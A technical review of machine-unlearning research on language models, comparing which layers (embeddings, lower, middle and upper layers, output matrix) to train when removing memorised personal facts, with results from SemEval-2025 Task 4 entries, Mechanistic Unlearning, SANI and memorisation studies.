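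Embeddings do contain general knowledge. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) grouped similar embedding rows and found that they held rich information about word meaning. In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) used word embeddings to answer factual questions, such as which city is a country's capital, by choosing the nearest vector from a list of candidates. This method beat BERT, an older transformer, by 1.6 percentage points, but it used separately trained embeddings with a much larger vocabulary, not a language model's own input matrix. It also depends on related words having similar vectors, and nothing in ordinary language relates a person's name to a random number.

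The most direct evidence comes from Eichin and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, in which training changed the input embeddings more than any other part of the model. When they included the embeddings in their ranking, most of the weights they selected were embedding weights. But zeroing those weights degraded the model's performance on control texts as quickly as on memorised ones. They concluded that the large updates were a side effect of training and that the embeddings did not store the memorised texts.

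That is one experiment on general text, and it deleted weights instead of retraining them. Stoehr and colleagues did not fine-tune the embeddings. None of these studies trained only the input embeddings on a forget set and then checked whether the model still gave private facts, so it is unknown how well that would work.

### When the input and output share a matrix

Some models use the same matrix for the input embedding and the output layer, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 and Gemma do this, while Pythia and Llama 3 do not (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters share the matrix and those with 8 billion or more don't. The February 2024 version of OLMo-1B also shares it, but the July 2024 version, which Ramakrishna and colleagues used for the SemEval competition,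 has two separate matrices.

With a shared matrix, the row for "900" is both the vector the model reads when "900" appears in a prompt and the vector that determines the score of "900" as the next token. Training therefore changes each row in two ways. The gradient through the input reaches only the rows of tokens that appear in the text. The gradient through the output reaches every row, and for token i it is

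(p_i − y_i) × r

where p_i is the probability the model gives to token i, y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and r is the final hidden state.

Suppose a developer applies gradient ascent to this matrix so that the model stops answering "900" to the question about Federica. This changes the row for "900", which is also the token's input embedding, so the hidden states change from layer 0 upwards in any prompt that contains "900". Training only the output layer leaves hidden states unchanged, as described earlier, only if the model has separate input and output matrices.

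When a model uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings, the output role tends to shape it more. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a version of OLMo-1B with a shared matrix, about 70 per cent of the gradient during the first 1,000 steps came through the output. They also linearly aligned the finished shared matrix from the February release with the separate matrices from the July release, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the output matrix and 0.53 with the input matrix. An experiment on a shared matrix is therefore a poor guide to what input embeddings do in a model that keeps them separate.

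This affects how to read an older experiment on GPT-2. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned different parts of the model on new text and measured memorisation with a membership inference attack, capping the false-positive rate at 10 per cent. The attack identified 81.6 per cent of the training samples after they had trained only the shared matrix on Wikipedia articles, compared with 19.2 per cent after they had trained the whole model.

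Mireshghallah and colleagues also planted 50 copies of the sentence "the secret number is 940955" in the training data, then ranked the number among all six-digit sequences by the probability the model gave each one. Their scores for the Wikipedia data imply a rank of roughly 570 out of a million after training only the shared matrix, compared with about 400,000 after training the whole model. They suspect that the shared matrix memorises so much because it is large and sits where the model predicts the next word. But their experiment can't show which of the matrix's two roles is responsible, and they studied how models learn text, not how to remove it.

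The same study trained only one of GPT-2's 12 blocks at a time. The attack identified between 20.8 and 22.6 per cent of the samples, whether the trained block was the first, fifth, eighth or twelfth. A model can apparently memorise new text at almost any depth if only that part is trained. The tendency towards lower layers in Pythia and GPT-Neo therefore reflects how training usually distributes changes across layers, and higher layers may be just as capable of storing text.

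### SHA256 and layers 0–5 of OLMo

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, applied layer-restricted fine-tuning to personal facts. They first ran causal tracing on 125 questions about the competition's invented people, including one about Federica Azure's Social Security number. In both the 32-layer 7B model and the 16-layer 1B model, restoring clean hidden states in layers 0–5 brought back the right answers. They concluded that these layers store the facts.

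This conclusion goes further than the tracing supports. A clean state near the bottom of the model is almost a clean input, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if a later layer looks up the fact. Nief and colleagues found late retrieval of this kind in other models. The answer in the Federica example is also weak evidence, because it is "900" and every invented Social Security number starts with those digits. A model could produce them without knowing anything about her. If Agrawal and Huang scored the other Social Security questions in the same way, those questions are also weak evidence of where the model stores personal numbers.

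For the unlearning step, they froze everything above layer 5 and trained the rest with a version of gradient difference:

loss = −L(F) + α × L(R)

The weight α controls how strongly training protects the retain set. It starts at 1.2. After each epoch (one pass through the data), α becomes 0.3 × 6^d + 0.8, rounded and kept between 1.2 and 2.8, where d is the rise in the retain loss since the start. If the retain loss has risen by 0.5, α is 1.5, and if it has risen by 1, α is 2.6.

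To choose which parts to train, they compared four options on the 7B model, training each for eight epochs on the public data. Text overlap is the ROUGE-L score from the regurgitation test, and answers is the share of questions the model got right. Good unlearning gives low numbers in the two forget columns and high numbers in the others.

| Part trained | Forget: overlap | Forget: answers | Retain: overlap | Retain: answers | Task aggregate | Attack resistance | MMLU |
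|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 0 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.341 | 0.587 | 0.197 | 0.391 |
| Layers 0–5, attention and MLP | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.896 | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.217 | 0.410 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.378 | 0.005 | 0.472 |
| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 0.467 | 0.292 | 0.952 | 0.839 | 0.572 | 0.010 | 0.477 |

Training all the layers removed every forget-set answer but also most of the answers the model should have kept. Training only layers 0–5 left 15 per cent of the forget-set answers and kept 95 per cent of the others. Within those layers, training the MLPs removed far more than training attention. Agrawal and Huang recommend training only the MLPs because this kept MMLU accuracy at 0.477, close to the original 0.509, although the model could still answer 29 per cent of the questions it was meant to forget.

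### Whether the choice of layers made the difference

The four runs had the same number of epochs but ended at very different levels of forgetting. The run on all 32 layers reduced forget-set accuracy to zero, so it had probably gone on for too long. Stopping it when accuracy was still 15 per cent might have preserved as many of the other answers as the run on layers 0–5 did. A fairer test would stop every run at the same level of forgetting and then compare how many other answers were lost. Size also complicates the comparison between MLPs and attention, because in OLMo-7B each block's MLP has about twice as many weights as its attention part.

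Agrawal and Huang didn't compare training layers 0–5 with training six other layers, such as 6–11, 13–18 or 26–31. This is the most important missing comparison, because the benefit might come from training fewer weights rather than from their location. Successful forgetting doesn't show that layers 0–5 store the facts, since training them can also disrupt a fact that the model stores in layer 20. The other competition entries don't provide the comparison either. The Adaptive RMU entry, for instance, trained three layers chosen on a validation set, but with a different loss.

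The official run showed that freezing the upper layers doesn't protect general knowledge. It used about twice as much data. The 7B model reached a task aggregate of 0.964, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.509 to 0.275. Guessing on this four-option exam gives 0.25, so the model lost about 90 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Ramakrishna and colleagues disqualified the entry because its MMLU accuracy was below the 0.371 threshold. Its final score of 0.711 would otherwise have beaten the winner's 0.706. The winning team, AILS-NTUA, also used gradient difference, but trained small added matrices called LoRA adapters, and its model kept an MMLU accuracy of 0.443.

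Agrawal and Huang blame overfitting to the larger dataset and suggest that bigger models need fewer updates. They contrast the 1B result with a "catastrophic 46% drop" in full-model approaches, but the 46% drop is their own 7B result, from training only layers 0–5. Training all the layers on the public data cut MMLU accuracy by 23%.

The model could reach a task aggregate of 0.964 only by also doing well on the retained documents, so the retain loss protected the documents it covered while most of the knowledge that MMLU tests disappeared. The entry's high resistance to membership inference, 0.894, is hard to interpret because a badly damaged model can also get a high score. Plain gradient ascent scored 0.912 on that measure with an MMLU accuracy of 0.269 and a task aggregate of zero.

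The 1B entry came second, with a task aggregate of 0.973. Agrawal and Huang report that it kept 88 per cent of its original MMLU accuracy, but that accuracy started at about 0.27 and fell to 0.243, slightly below chance. The other four teams in the top five scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU. The 1B model had almost no measurable general knowledge to lose, so its result can't show whether training only the lower layers would have preserved any.

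## Middle layers

Training only layers 0–5 removed many facts from OLMo, but causal tracing on GPT-2 XL had peaked higher, at layer 15 of 48. Results like that led to an account of factual recall in which MLPs retrieve the model's stored information about a person, and attention in later layers extracts the detail needed to complete the prompt. Several unlearning methods use this account, or similar measurements, to select which layers to train. In 32-layer models, the selected layers range from 2–8 to 24–26.

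### Lookup and extraction

Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP in the middle layers works as a memory. At the last token of a name, the MLP's input encodes who the person is, and its output adds what the model has memorised about them. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in later layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, in which case a fact need not be stored in any particular one of those layers.

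Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps in more detail. They used GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Their account has three steps:

1. At the last token of the name, MLPs in the lower and middle layers add many attributes of the subject.
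2. Attention brings the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to select the right attribute from the name and adds it at the last token.

To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the state at the end of the name and took the 50 top-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured the share of the 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose with depth to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the name's input embeddings. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut the share at layer 40 by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

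For the second step, they stopped the last token from attending to either the relation or the name, in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent, while blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60 per cent. The name's effect came at higher layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token first.

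The evidence for the third step is less uniform. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer produced an output at the last token that ranked the answer first under the logit lens, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the hidden state at the name, so attention was selecting it from many candidates rather than copying the top one. In 30.2 per cent of these cases, the weights of a single attention head linked the name to the answer. Most of those heads were in layers 24–45 of 48, so training only the lower and middle MLPs would leave some stored associations unchanged.

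These findings all concern well-known subjects. The Wikipedia measure counts words associated with a subject, and a random phone number has none. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is approximate, especially in early layers.

The account may not fit every family of models either. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLPs had the largest effects at the name in GPT-2 XL and the 16-layer LLaMA-3.2-1B, while early attention had the largest effects in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, both with 28 layers. But when they restored a clean state while keeping attention at its corrupted values, the effect in the Qwen-based models barely fell, whereas one would expect a larger drop if attention were essential. They attribute this to the method, and report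 that zeroing five layers at a time again pointed to attention. One possible explanation is that early attention in Qwen assembles the name, which the model needs before it can look anything up. Attention would then be important even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

### Training the lookup MLPs

If upper layers only extract facts, training them could stop the model from giving Federica Azure's number in answer to one kind of question but not another. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on Gemma-7B (28 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers). They compared training the lookup MLPs with training parts chosen by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a faster approximation that uses gradients. They call such methods "output tracing" because they measure only the effect on the final answer.

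One set of facts listed which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes played. To find the lookup MLPs, Guo and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict the sport and chose the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in the other two models. All are in the lower third, close to the depth Agrawal and Huang chose for OLMo, even though the lookup account is known for emphasizing middle layers.

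The other set, CounterFact, covers many kinds of fact, so its answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. For this set they used path patching, which corrupts the signal along one route between two components and leaves the other routes alone. They first found the attention heads and MLPs that directly changed the score of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. They then searched for the MLPs that had the most influence through those components, and treated these as the lookup MLPs. Output tracing selected different MLPs, favouring later ones in Gemma-7B, although in Gemma-2-9B causal tracing also found some of the early ones.

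They fine-tuned only the chosen parts in each selection. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of weights. In the unlearning test, the model had to forget every basketball player. The forget loss used log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss stops changing the model as p approaches zero. Two other terms preserved the other athletes' sports and the model's predictions on ordinary text. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and the first three result columns cover athletes.

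| Part trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

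Training the components selected by attribution patching seemed to suppress the answer completely on the original prompt. But when given four sports to choose from, the model still picked basketball for 77 per cent of the players, so the training had suppressed the answer to only one form of the question. Training the lookup MLPs lowered the figure to 11 per cent, and training the whole model lowered it to 20 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so neither result shows much remaining knowledge. A score well below chance may mean that the model had learned to avoid the word "basketball", since that was the answer for every forgotten player.

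Changing the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes is a better test, because no single rule covers them all. On multiple-choice questions, models with retrained lookup MLPs gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models retrained only in the parts picked out by causal tracing, or retrained in full. Retraining the lookup MLPs also gave better multiple-choice results than retraining an equally large random set of MLPs, on both the sports facts and CounterFact.

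This control, which the OLMo experiment on layers 0–5 lacked, suggests that the choice of MLPs matters, not just the number of weights trained. The comparison was not entirely fair, though. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which parts they trained, but they tuned it only for the lookup MLPs, the causal-tracing selection and the whole model. For the random MLPs, they reused the rate that suited the lookup MLPs.

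The relearning test gives less support for the lookup MLPs. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20 per cent for models with edited lookup MLPs. But editing random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was also competitive with editing the lookup MLPs, so the result is stronger evidence against output tracing than for the lookup MLPs in particular. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 per cent, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

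Probes on the edited models gave similar results. After training guided by output tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from some early layers with almost 100 per cent accuracy. This was inevitable where the trained MLPs came after those layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training random MLPs disrupted the probe about as much as training the lookup MLPs.

The athletes' sports were facts from pretraining, with only three possible answers. A probe of this kind couldn't be trained to find a phone number, so a developer would need something closer to the path-patching search. Models may also retrieve facts from fine-tuning by a second route that the lookup MLPs don't control. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* reports that retrieval at the end of the prompt was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

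### Adaptive RMU at every depth of OLMo-1B

Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, compared depths on the competition's own data, which include invented phone numbers and Social Security numbers. Their method, Adaptive RMU (representation misdirection unlearning), trains a model to produce the wrong hidden states for texts in the forget set. For a chosen layer l, the loss is

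loss = average over F of ‖h_new − β‖h_old‖u‖² + α × average over R of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_old is the original model's state after layer l at one token, h_new is the changed model's state, and u is a fixed random direction. The first term pushes the states for Federica's biography towards u, so that the layers above receive a vector unrelated to her. The second term keeps the states for retained texts as they were in the original model. The target's length is β times the length of the original state, so if the original state has length 20 and β is 5, the target has length 100. Plain RMU uses one target length for all texts, and it works less well in middle and later layers.

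Only layers l − 2, l − 1 and l change. OLMo-1B has 16 layers, so there are 14 possible sets of three neighbours, and Dosajh and Sanghi tried them all. These are seven of the results:

| Layers trained | Task aggregate | Attack resistance | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 3–5 | 0.433 | 0.490 | 0.254 | 0.392 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
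| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |

Dosajh and Sanghi preferred layers 12–14, which had the best final score. They call these layers middle-to-later, though they are in the upper third of the model. The lead comes entirely from resistance to membership inference. Layers 12–14 scored 0.835 on resistance, which corresponds to an attack AUC of about 0.58 or 0.42, close to chance. Layers 5–7 scored 0.357, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82 or 0.18. On the task aggregate, which measures forgetting and retention directly, layers 5–7 did best and layers 8–10 came second.

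Small differences in the table probably mean little. Layers 10–12 scored 0.282 on the task aggregate and layers 11–13 scored 0.582, even though the two sets share two of their three layers. MMLU accuracy stayed near chance throughout, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about damage to general knowledge.

Dosajh and Sanghi conclude that facts such as phone numbers and Social Security numbers are easier to unlearn in later layers. But the task aggregate score also covers short stories and Wikipedia biographies, and they don't give separate results for the personal identifiers at each depth. Training only layers 12–14 also leaves layers 0–11 unchanged, so a probe could still read any information it could read there before.

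For the 32-layer 7B model, they used layers 24–26, which start at the same relative depth, without comparing them with other layers. Their entry came fourth, but its published scores are inconsistent. The final score should be the mean of the task aggregate (0.387), attack resistance (0.872) and MMLU accuracy (0.485), which is 0.581, but it is listed as 0.376. If the other figures are right, the resistance was 0.256, and the advantage that justified using the upper layers in the small model did not appear in the large one.

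Agrawal and Huang, by contrast, trained layers 0–5 of the same 1B model and reached a task aggregate of 0.973 in the official evaluation, far above Adaptive RMU's best score at any depth. Yet Adaptive RMU did poorly with several sets of layers in that range, scoring only 0.433 with layers 3–5, for example. The entries used different losses and trained different numbers of layers, so comparing them can't show which depth is best. The comparison suggests that the training method can matter at least as much as the depth.

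### Faces, names and the MLPs between them

Ko and colleagues had more evidence about where the information is stored before they chose their layers. In *Where Identity Lives* (August 2026), causal tracing, weight transfers and gradient comparisons together pointed to early-to-middle MLPs in the language part of models that answer questions about images.

They then tested the choice by unlearning. They ranked the MLPs by how much restoring their outputs at the image tokens brought back the answer, left out layers 0 and 1, and trained the top quarter with NPO. These were layers 7–10, 13–15 and 18 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and layers 7–13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the percentage of Qwen's answers that another language model judged to reveal a true fact about the person in the photograph. The ranks refer to tracing effect, not depth.

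| Part trained | People to forget | People to retain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| Top-ranked MLPs | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Middle-ranked MLPs | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Lowest-ranked MLPs | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention near its tracing peak | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Training only the top-ranked MLPs produced more forgetting and better retention than training the whole model or the middle-ranked MLPs, so here the advantage doesn't depend on when training stopped. The attention layers had a strong tracing effect, but training them removed little, as one would expect if they carry the answer without storing it.

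The collapse of the other two sets is harder to interpret. Gentler training might have given them a better balance. If either set included layer 0, whose MLP affects GPT-2's output on every task, that alone could explain much of the damage.

Ko and colleagues added a second loss that preserved the model's answers about hair, clothing and background in the same photographs. With it, the forget figure fell to 36.0 and the retain figure was 74.9. Forgetting was much weaker when they doubled the share of people to forget from 5 to 10 per cent, with the forget figure falling only from 89 to 73. Applying NPO to the whole language model lowered it to 68 but reduced retention more.

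The edited model also resisted relearning fairly well. After it was retrained on 10 to 30 per cent of the forgotten people, its share of correct answers about the rest rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 8.7 when NPO had been applied to the whole language model.

Tracing identified almost the same layers regardless of who was in the photographs. On Qwen2.5-VL, three separate groups of 25 people gave the same seven layers as the original forget set, and a fourth group differed by one layer. A developer could therefore choose the layers once for each model. But this stability also means that the method finds where a model processes faces in general, so singling out one person within those layers depends on the forget set.

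The results for names are more relevant to personal facts in text. In LLaVA, the MLP effect for names peaked in layers 0–5, below the peak for faces. When Ko and colleagues trained the MLPs with the largest effects for names, all answers about retained people stayed on topic, compared with 88 per cent after training the whole language model to a similar level of forgetting. This evidence is weak because, before unlearning, the model filled in only 16 per cent of the blanks correctly for the people it had to forget. All the profiles were also synthetic, and each result comes from a single run.

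### Entity signatures in middle-to-late layers

A 2026 study of famous musicians points higher up. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* describes a method called ERUF, whose first step is to find a "signature" for each subject in the MLPs. The researchers used 5,824 prompts about 11 music acts, including Taylor Swift and Queen. At each layer, they averaged the MLP activations over all the tokens in a prompt and standardised them. The signature is then

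v = mean(prompts about the subject) − mean(other prompts)

Cohen's d measured how well each layer distinguished the subject. It is the difference between the average projection onto v of activations from prompts about the subject and that from other prompts, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if prompts about Taylor Swift averaged 3, other prompts averaged 1 and the standard deviation was 1, d would be 2. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, d was highest in the middle-to-late layers.

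Like a probe, d measures how easily one can identify the person a prompt is about from a layer's activity, not whether that layer affects the answer or stores the facts. A high d at layer 20 could result from a lookup at layer 5, so the result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' choice of lower layers.

After finding the signatures, ERUF places temporary modules in the layers where they are strong. Each module shrinks the hidden state's component along v whenever that component is unusually large. The researchers then train the model to behave the same way without the modules. The lasting changes are small matrices added to attention, but the researchers found the signatures in the MLPs. They also didn't compare these layers with others, so ERUF's results can't show that the location was responsible.

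Those results nonetheless show strong suppression. On Llama-3.1-8B, indirect questions, such as those using aliases or descriptions, recovered information about the forgotten acts 20 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent. Questions in other languages still recovered it 33 per cent of the time. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the subject's name disappeared from the answers, but the probability of words associated with the subject roughly tripled. ERUF could also suppress information about related musicians that the model was supposed to retain.

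## Upper layers and the output layer

Training only a model's upper layers, such as layers 12–14 of OLMo-1B, can quickly stop it from stating a fact, but the unchanged hidden states in the lower layers may still contain that fact.

### How a small change silences a number

Suppose a model gives the correct next digits of Federica Azure's Social Security number a score of 12 and the highest-scoring wrong digits a score of 10. The correct digits are e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the wrong ones. Lowering the correct digits' score by 3 makes the wrong digits about 2.7 times as likely as the correct ones, so a model that always picks the top-ranked token now gives a wrong number.

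Each score is the dot product of one row of the output matrix, w, and the final hidden state, r (ignoring any fixed offset). The smallest change to the row that lowers the score by 3 is

Δw = −3r / ‖r‖²

which has a length of 3/‖r‖. If r has a length of 60, the row moves by only 0.05. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* makes a similar argument about the final layers in general: a small change to their weights can shift the output probabilities sharply and leave the deeper representations intact.

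The same change also affects prompts about other people. For a prompt with final state r′, the score of those digits changes by −3 × (r · r′)/‖r‖². A question about someone else's Social Security number probably produces a similar final state. If r′ is as long as r and the cosine between them is 0.9, the score falls by 2.7. Training on a retain set can steer the change towards whatever distinguishes Federica's state from the others, but a change to the output matrix can rely only on differences already present in the final states.

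If the input and output matrices are separate, anyone who has the weights and an old copy of the output matrix can restore the original answers exactly by putting the old matrix back. Without an old copy, an attacker could train a new one. Reisizadeh and colleagues built their probes in essentially this way, starting from the unlearned model's own output layer and generating whole answers. They consider this a stricter test than a multiple-choice probe, because a model can fail every multiple-choice question while its hidden states still contain enough information to generate the answer.

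### Where ordinary unlearning has its effect

Even when developers train every layer, much of the effect may appear in the upper layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares hidden states for the same inputs before and after unlearning, in five languages. Their cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese, then fell sharply. The study concludes that the sensitive knowledge remained largely intact. But cosine similarity can stay high despite a small but important change. If the component encoding Federica's number made up 1 per cent of a hidden state's squared length, removing it would still leave a similarity of about 0.995.

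*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests the upper layers by restoring parts of the original computation. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The vectors v are weights, while the coefficients m depend on the prompt. In unlearned LLaMA and OLMo models, restoring the original coefficients in only the last two or three layers raised a knowledge recovery score to 0.8 or more, where 1 means full recovery. The study concludes that unlearning mostly changes how the model uses its stored vectors rather than the vectors themselves. However, the restored coefficients come from a model that can still produce the answer, so they can reintroduce the fact. The recovery alone doesn't prove that the unlearned model's lower layers had kept it.

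A probe avoids this problem if its training data doesn't contain the answers. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in hidden states, uses such a probe on an artificial language. The study fine-tunes a model on text that no longer uses some of the language's rules, trains the probe only on the remaining rules, and tests whether it can read symbols produced by the deleted ones. High accuracy would mean that the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the others.

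Studies of individual layers give mixed results. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning at layer 30 did not even suppress the answers, while unlearning at layers 9 and 16 reduced recall of the forget set, measured with the logit lens, to 1.50 per cent in English and 1.18 per cent in Hindi. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the final blocks changed synthetic facts as accurately as fine-tuning other blocks and did less damage to the remaining facts, even though causal tracing highlighted the first attention layer and the middle MLPs. These results can both be right, because replacing one answer with another is a different task from making a model forget. Accurate editing also shows only that the output changed. If the later layers mostly read out an answer formed in earlier layers, as *TULIP* (2026) proposes, the old answer could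 remain in the hidden states of those earlier layers.

### SANI: resetting half of the last layer

*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) presents SANI, a method for organisations such as hospitals that want to share a model they have fine-tuned on confidential records. SANI resets a random half of the neurons in the last layer, then retrains the model on its original data, excluding blacklisted words from the prediction targets.

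SANI was tested on BERT-base, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and on the smallest GPT-2. Both models have 12 layers. For BERT, blacklisted words were never masked, but they stayed in the context. For GPT-2, each blacklisted word was replaced with a padding token that the loss ignored, which also removed the word from the context.

In the medical experiment, they fine-tuned both models for 64 epochs on hospital discharge summaries from a collection of 928, in which realistic substitutes had replaced the patients' real details. They then ran SANI for 13 epochs, about 20 per cent as many as in the original training. Their privacy score is 1 if the model predicts no identifying words and 0 if it reproduces all of them.

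They compared SANI with two alternatives. One skipped the reset and only retrained the model. The other, called pruning, reset neurons in every layer, sparing the 1 per cent with the largest weights and resetting 20 per cent of the rest. After one epoch, BERT's privacy score had risen by about 0.20 with retraining alone, 0.30 with SANI and 0.32 with pruning. By the end, SANI and pruning had nearly reached the score of a model that had never been trained to predict identifiers, while retraining alone still scored lower.

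Medical fine-tuning had raised BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words from 0.57 to 0.72. The reset lowered it, but SANI brought it back to about the same level by the end, while pruning left it slightly lower. In GPT-2 too, regurgitation fell rapidly after one epoch, and SANI gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy. GPT-2's accuracy was lower than BERT's throughout, which Boutet and Magnana attribute to the missing context.

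They also applied SANI to the standard pre-trained BERT, using part of BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that BERT was trained on. They labelled 380 words as confidential, mostly names of people, places and organisations, which appeared 1,953,000 times. BERT produced these words 470,000 times before unlearning, 60,000 times after one epoch and 30,000 times after two. Its score for classifying the emotion in tweets stayed between 0.92 and 0.93.

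However, regurgitation of very rare words rose slightly. Boutet and Magnana suggest that the model had fewer words left to choose from, which made rare ones more likely. This is worrying for privacy because an unusual surname or a phone number is likely to be rare in the training data. The overall count hides this rise because the 380 words appeared more than 5,000 times each on average. The count also includes blacklisted words that the model predicts in the wrong place, so it doesn't measure whether the model can still link a particular person to a private fact.

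SANI's success doesn't show that the last layer held the identifiers. Resetting neurons in every layer gave similar privacy, and retraining without any reset achieved two thirds of SANI's gain in the first epoch. Boutet and Magnana didn't try resetting half of a lower layer, which would have been the most useful comparison. They also don't mention freezing any layers during retraining, so the lower layers may have changed too.

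It is also unclear whether the reset affected only the top of the model. They describe the reset layer as the last linear layer, which uses the information gathered by attention to predict words. If this is the matrix that scores the vocabulary, resetting it would also change the bottom of the model, because BERT and GPT-2 normally use the same matrix for the input embedding. They tested only the models' predictions, and did not probe the hidden states or try to recover the identifiers by further training.

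### Training only the top on private text

Researchers can also study the upper layers by training only those layers on new text and measuring how much of it the model reveals. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a lot of leakage after training only GPT-2's shared embedding and output matrix. They also tested adapters, which are small modules added inside every block while the original weights stay frozen.

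The table shows the share of Wikipedia training samples that a membership inference attack identified, and the exposure of the planted six-digit secret across three datasets. Exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank), so a secret that ranks first among all six-digit numbers has an exposure of about 20.

| Part trained | Weights trained (millions) | Samples identified (%) | Exposure of the secret |
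|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 124.4 | 19.2 | 1.3–7.0 |
| Shared matrix | 38.6 | 81.6 | 10.8–12.0 |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 | 16.8 | 2.0–14.5 |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 | 15.2 | 0.4–4.5 |

On two of the three datasets, the larger adapters exposed the secret number more than the shared matrix did. Their highest exposure, 14.5, means the secret ranked about 42nd out of a million. A model can therefore learn a secret well through changes spread over all its blocks, even when the membership attack finds few of its training samples.

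Mireshghallah and colleagues compared the two halves of GPT-2, and the results don't support a simple link between leakage and closeness to the output. With the matrix frozen, training the upper six blocks gave a better balance between prediction quality and leakage than training the lower six, even though each half has 42 million weights. The model also kept improving on new text for longest when only the matrix was trained, which may have given it more time to memorise.

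Wang and Li (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers, generated 1,000 samples from each model, and checked the samples for copied or paraphrased text with plagiarism-detection software. When they fine-tuned all of the smallest model on data that repeated each paper 20 times, the software flagged more than 50 per cent of the samples as paraphrases. It found almost no copied or paraphrased text at any model size when they trained only the top of the model.

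Wang and Li call this "head-only" fine-tuning, but they trained the last two blocks as well as the output layer. Their test also differs from a membership attack, which can detect a small rise in the probability of a training text. Theirs requires the model to produce something close to that text without being given its opening words. Training the top layers could raise the probability of Federica's number enough for an attacker to pick it out from a list of candidates, even if the model almost never wrote it unprompted.

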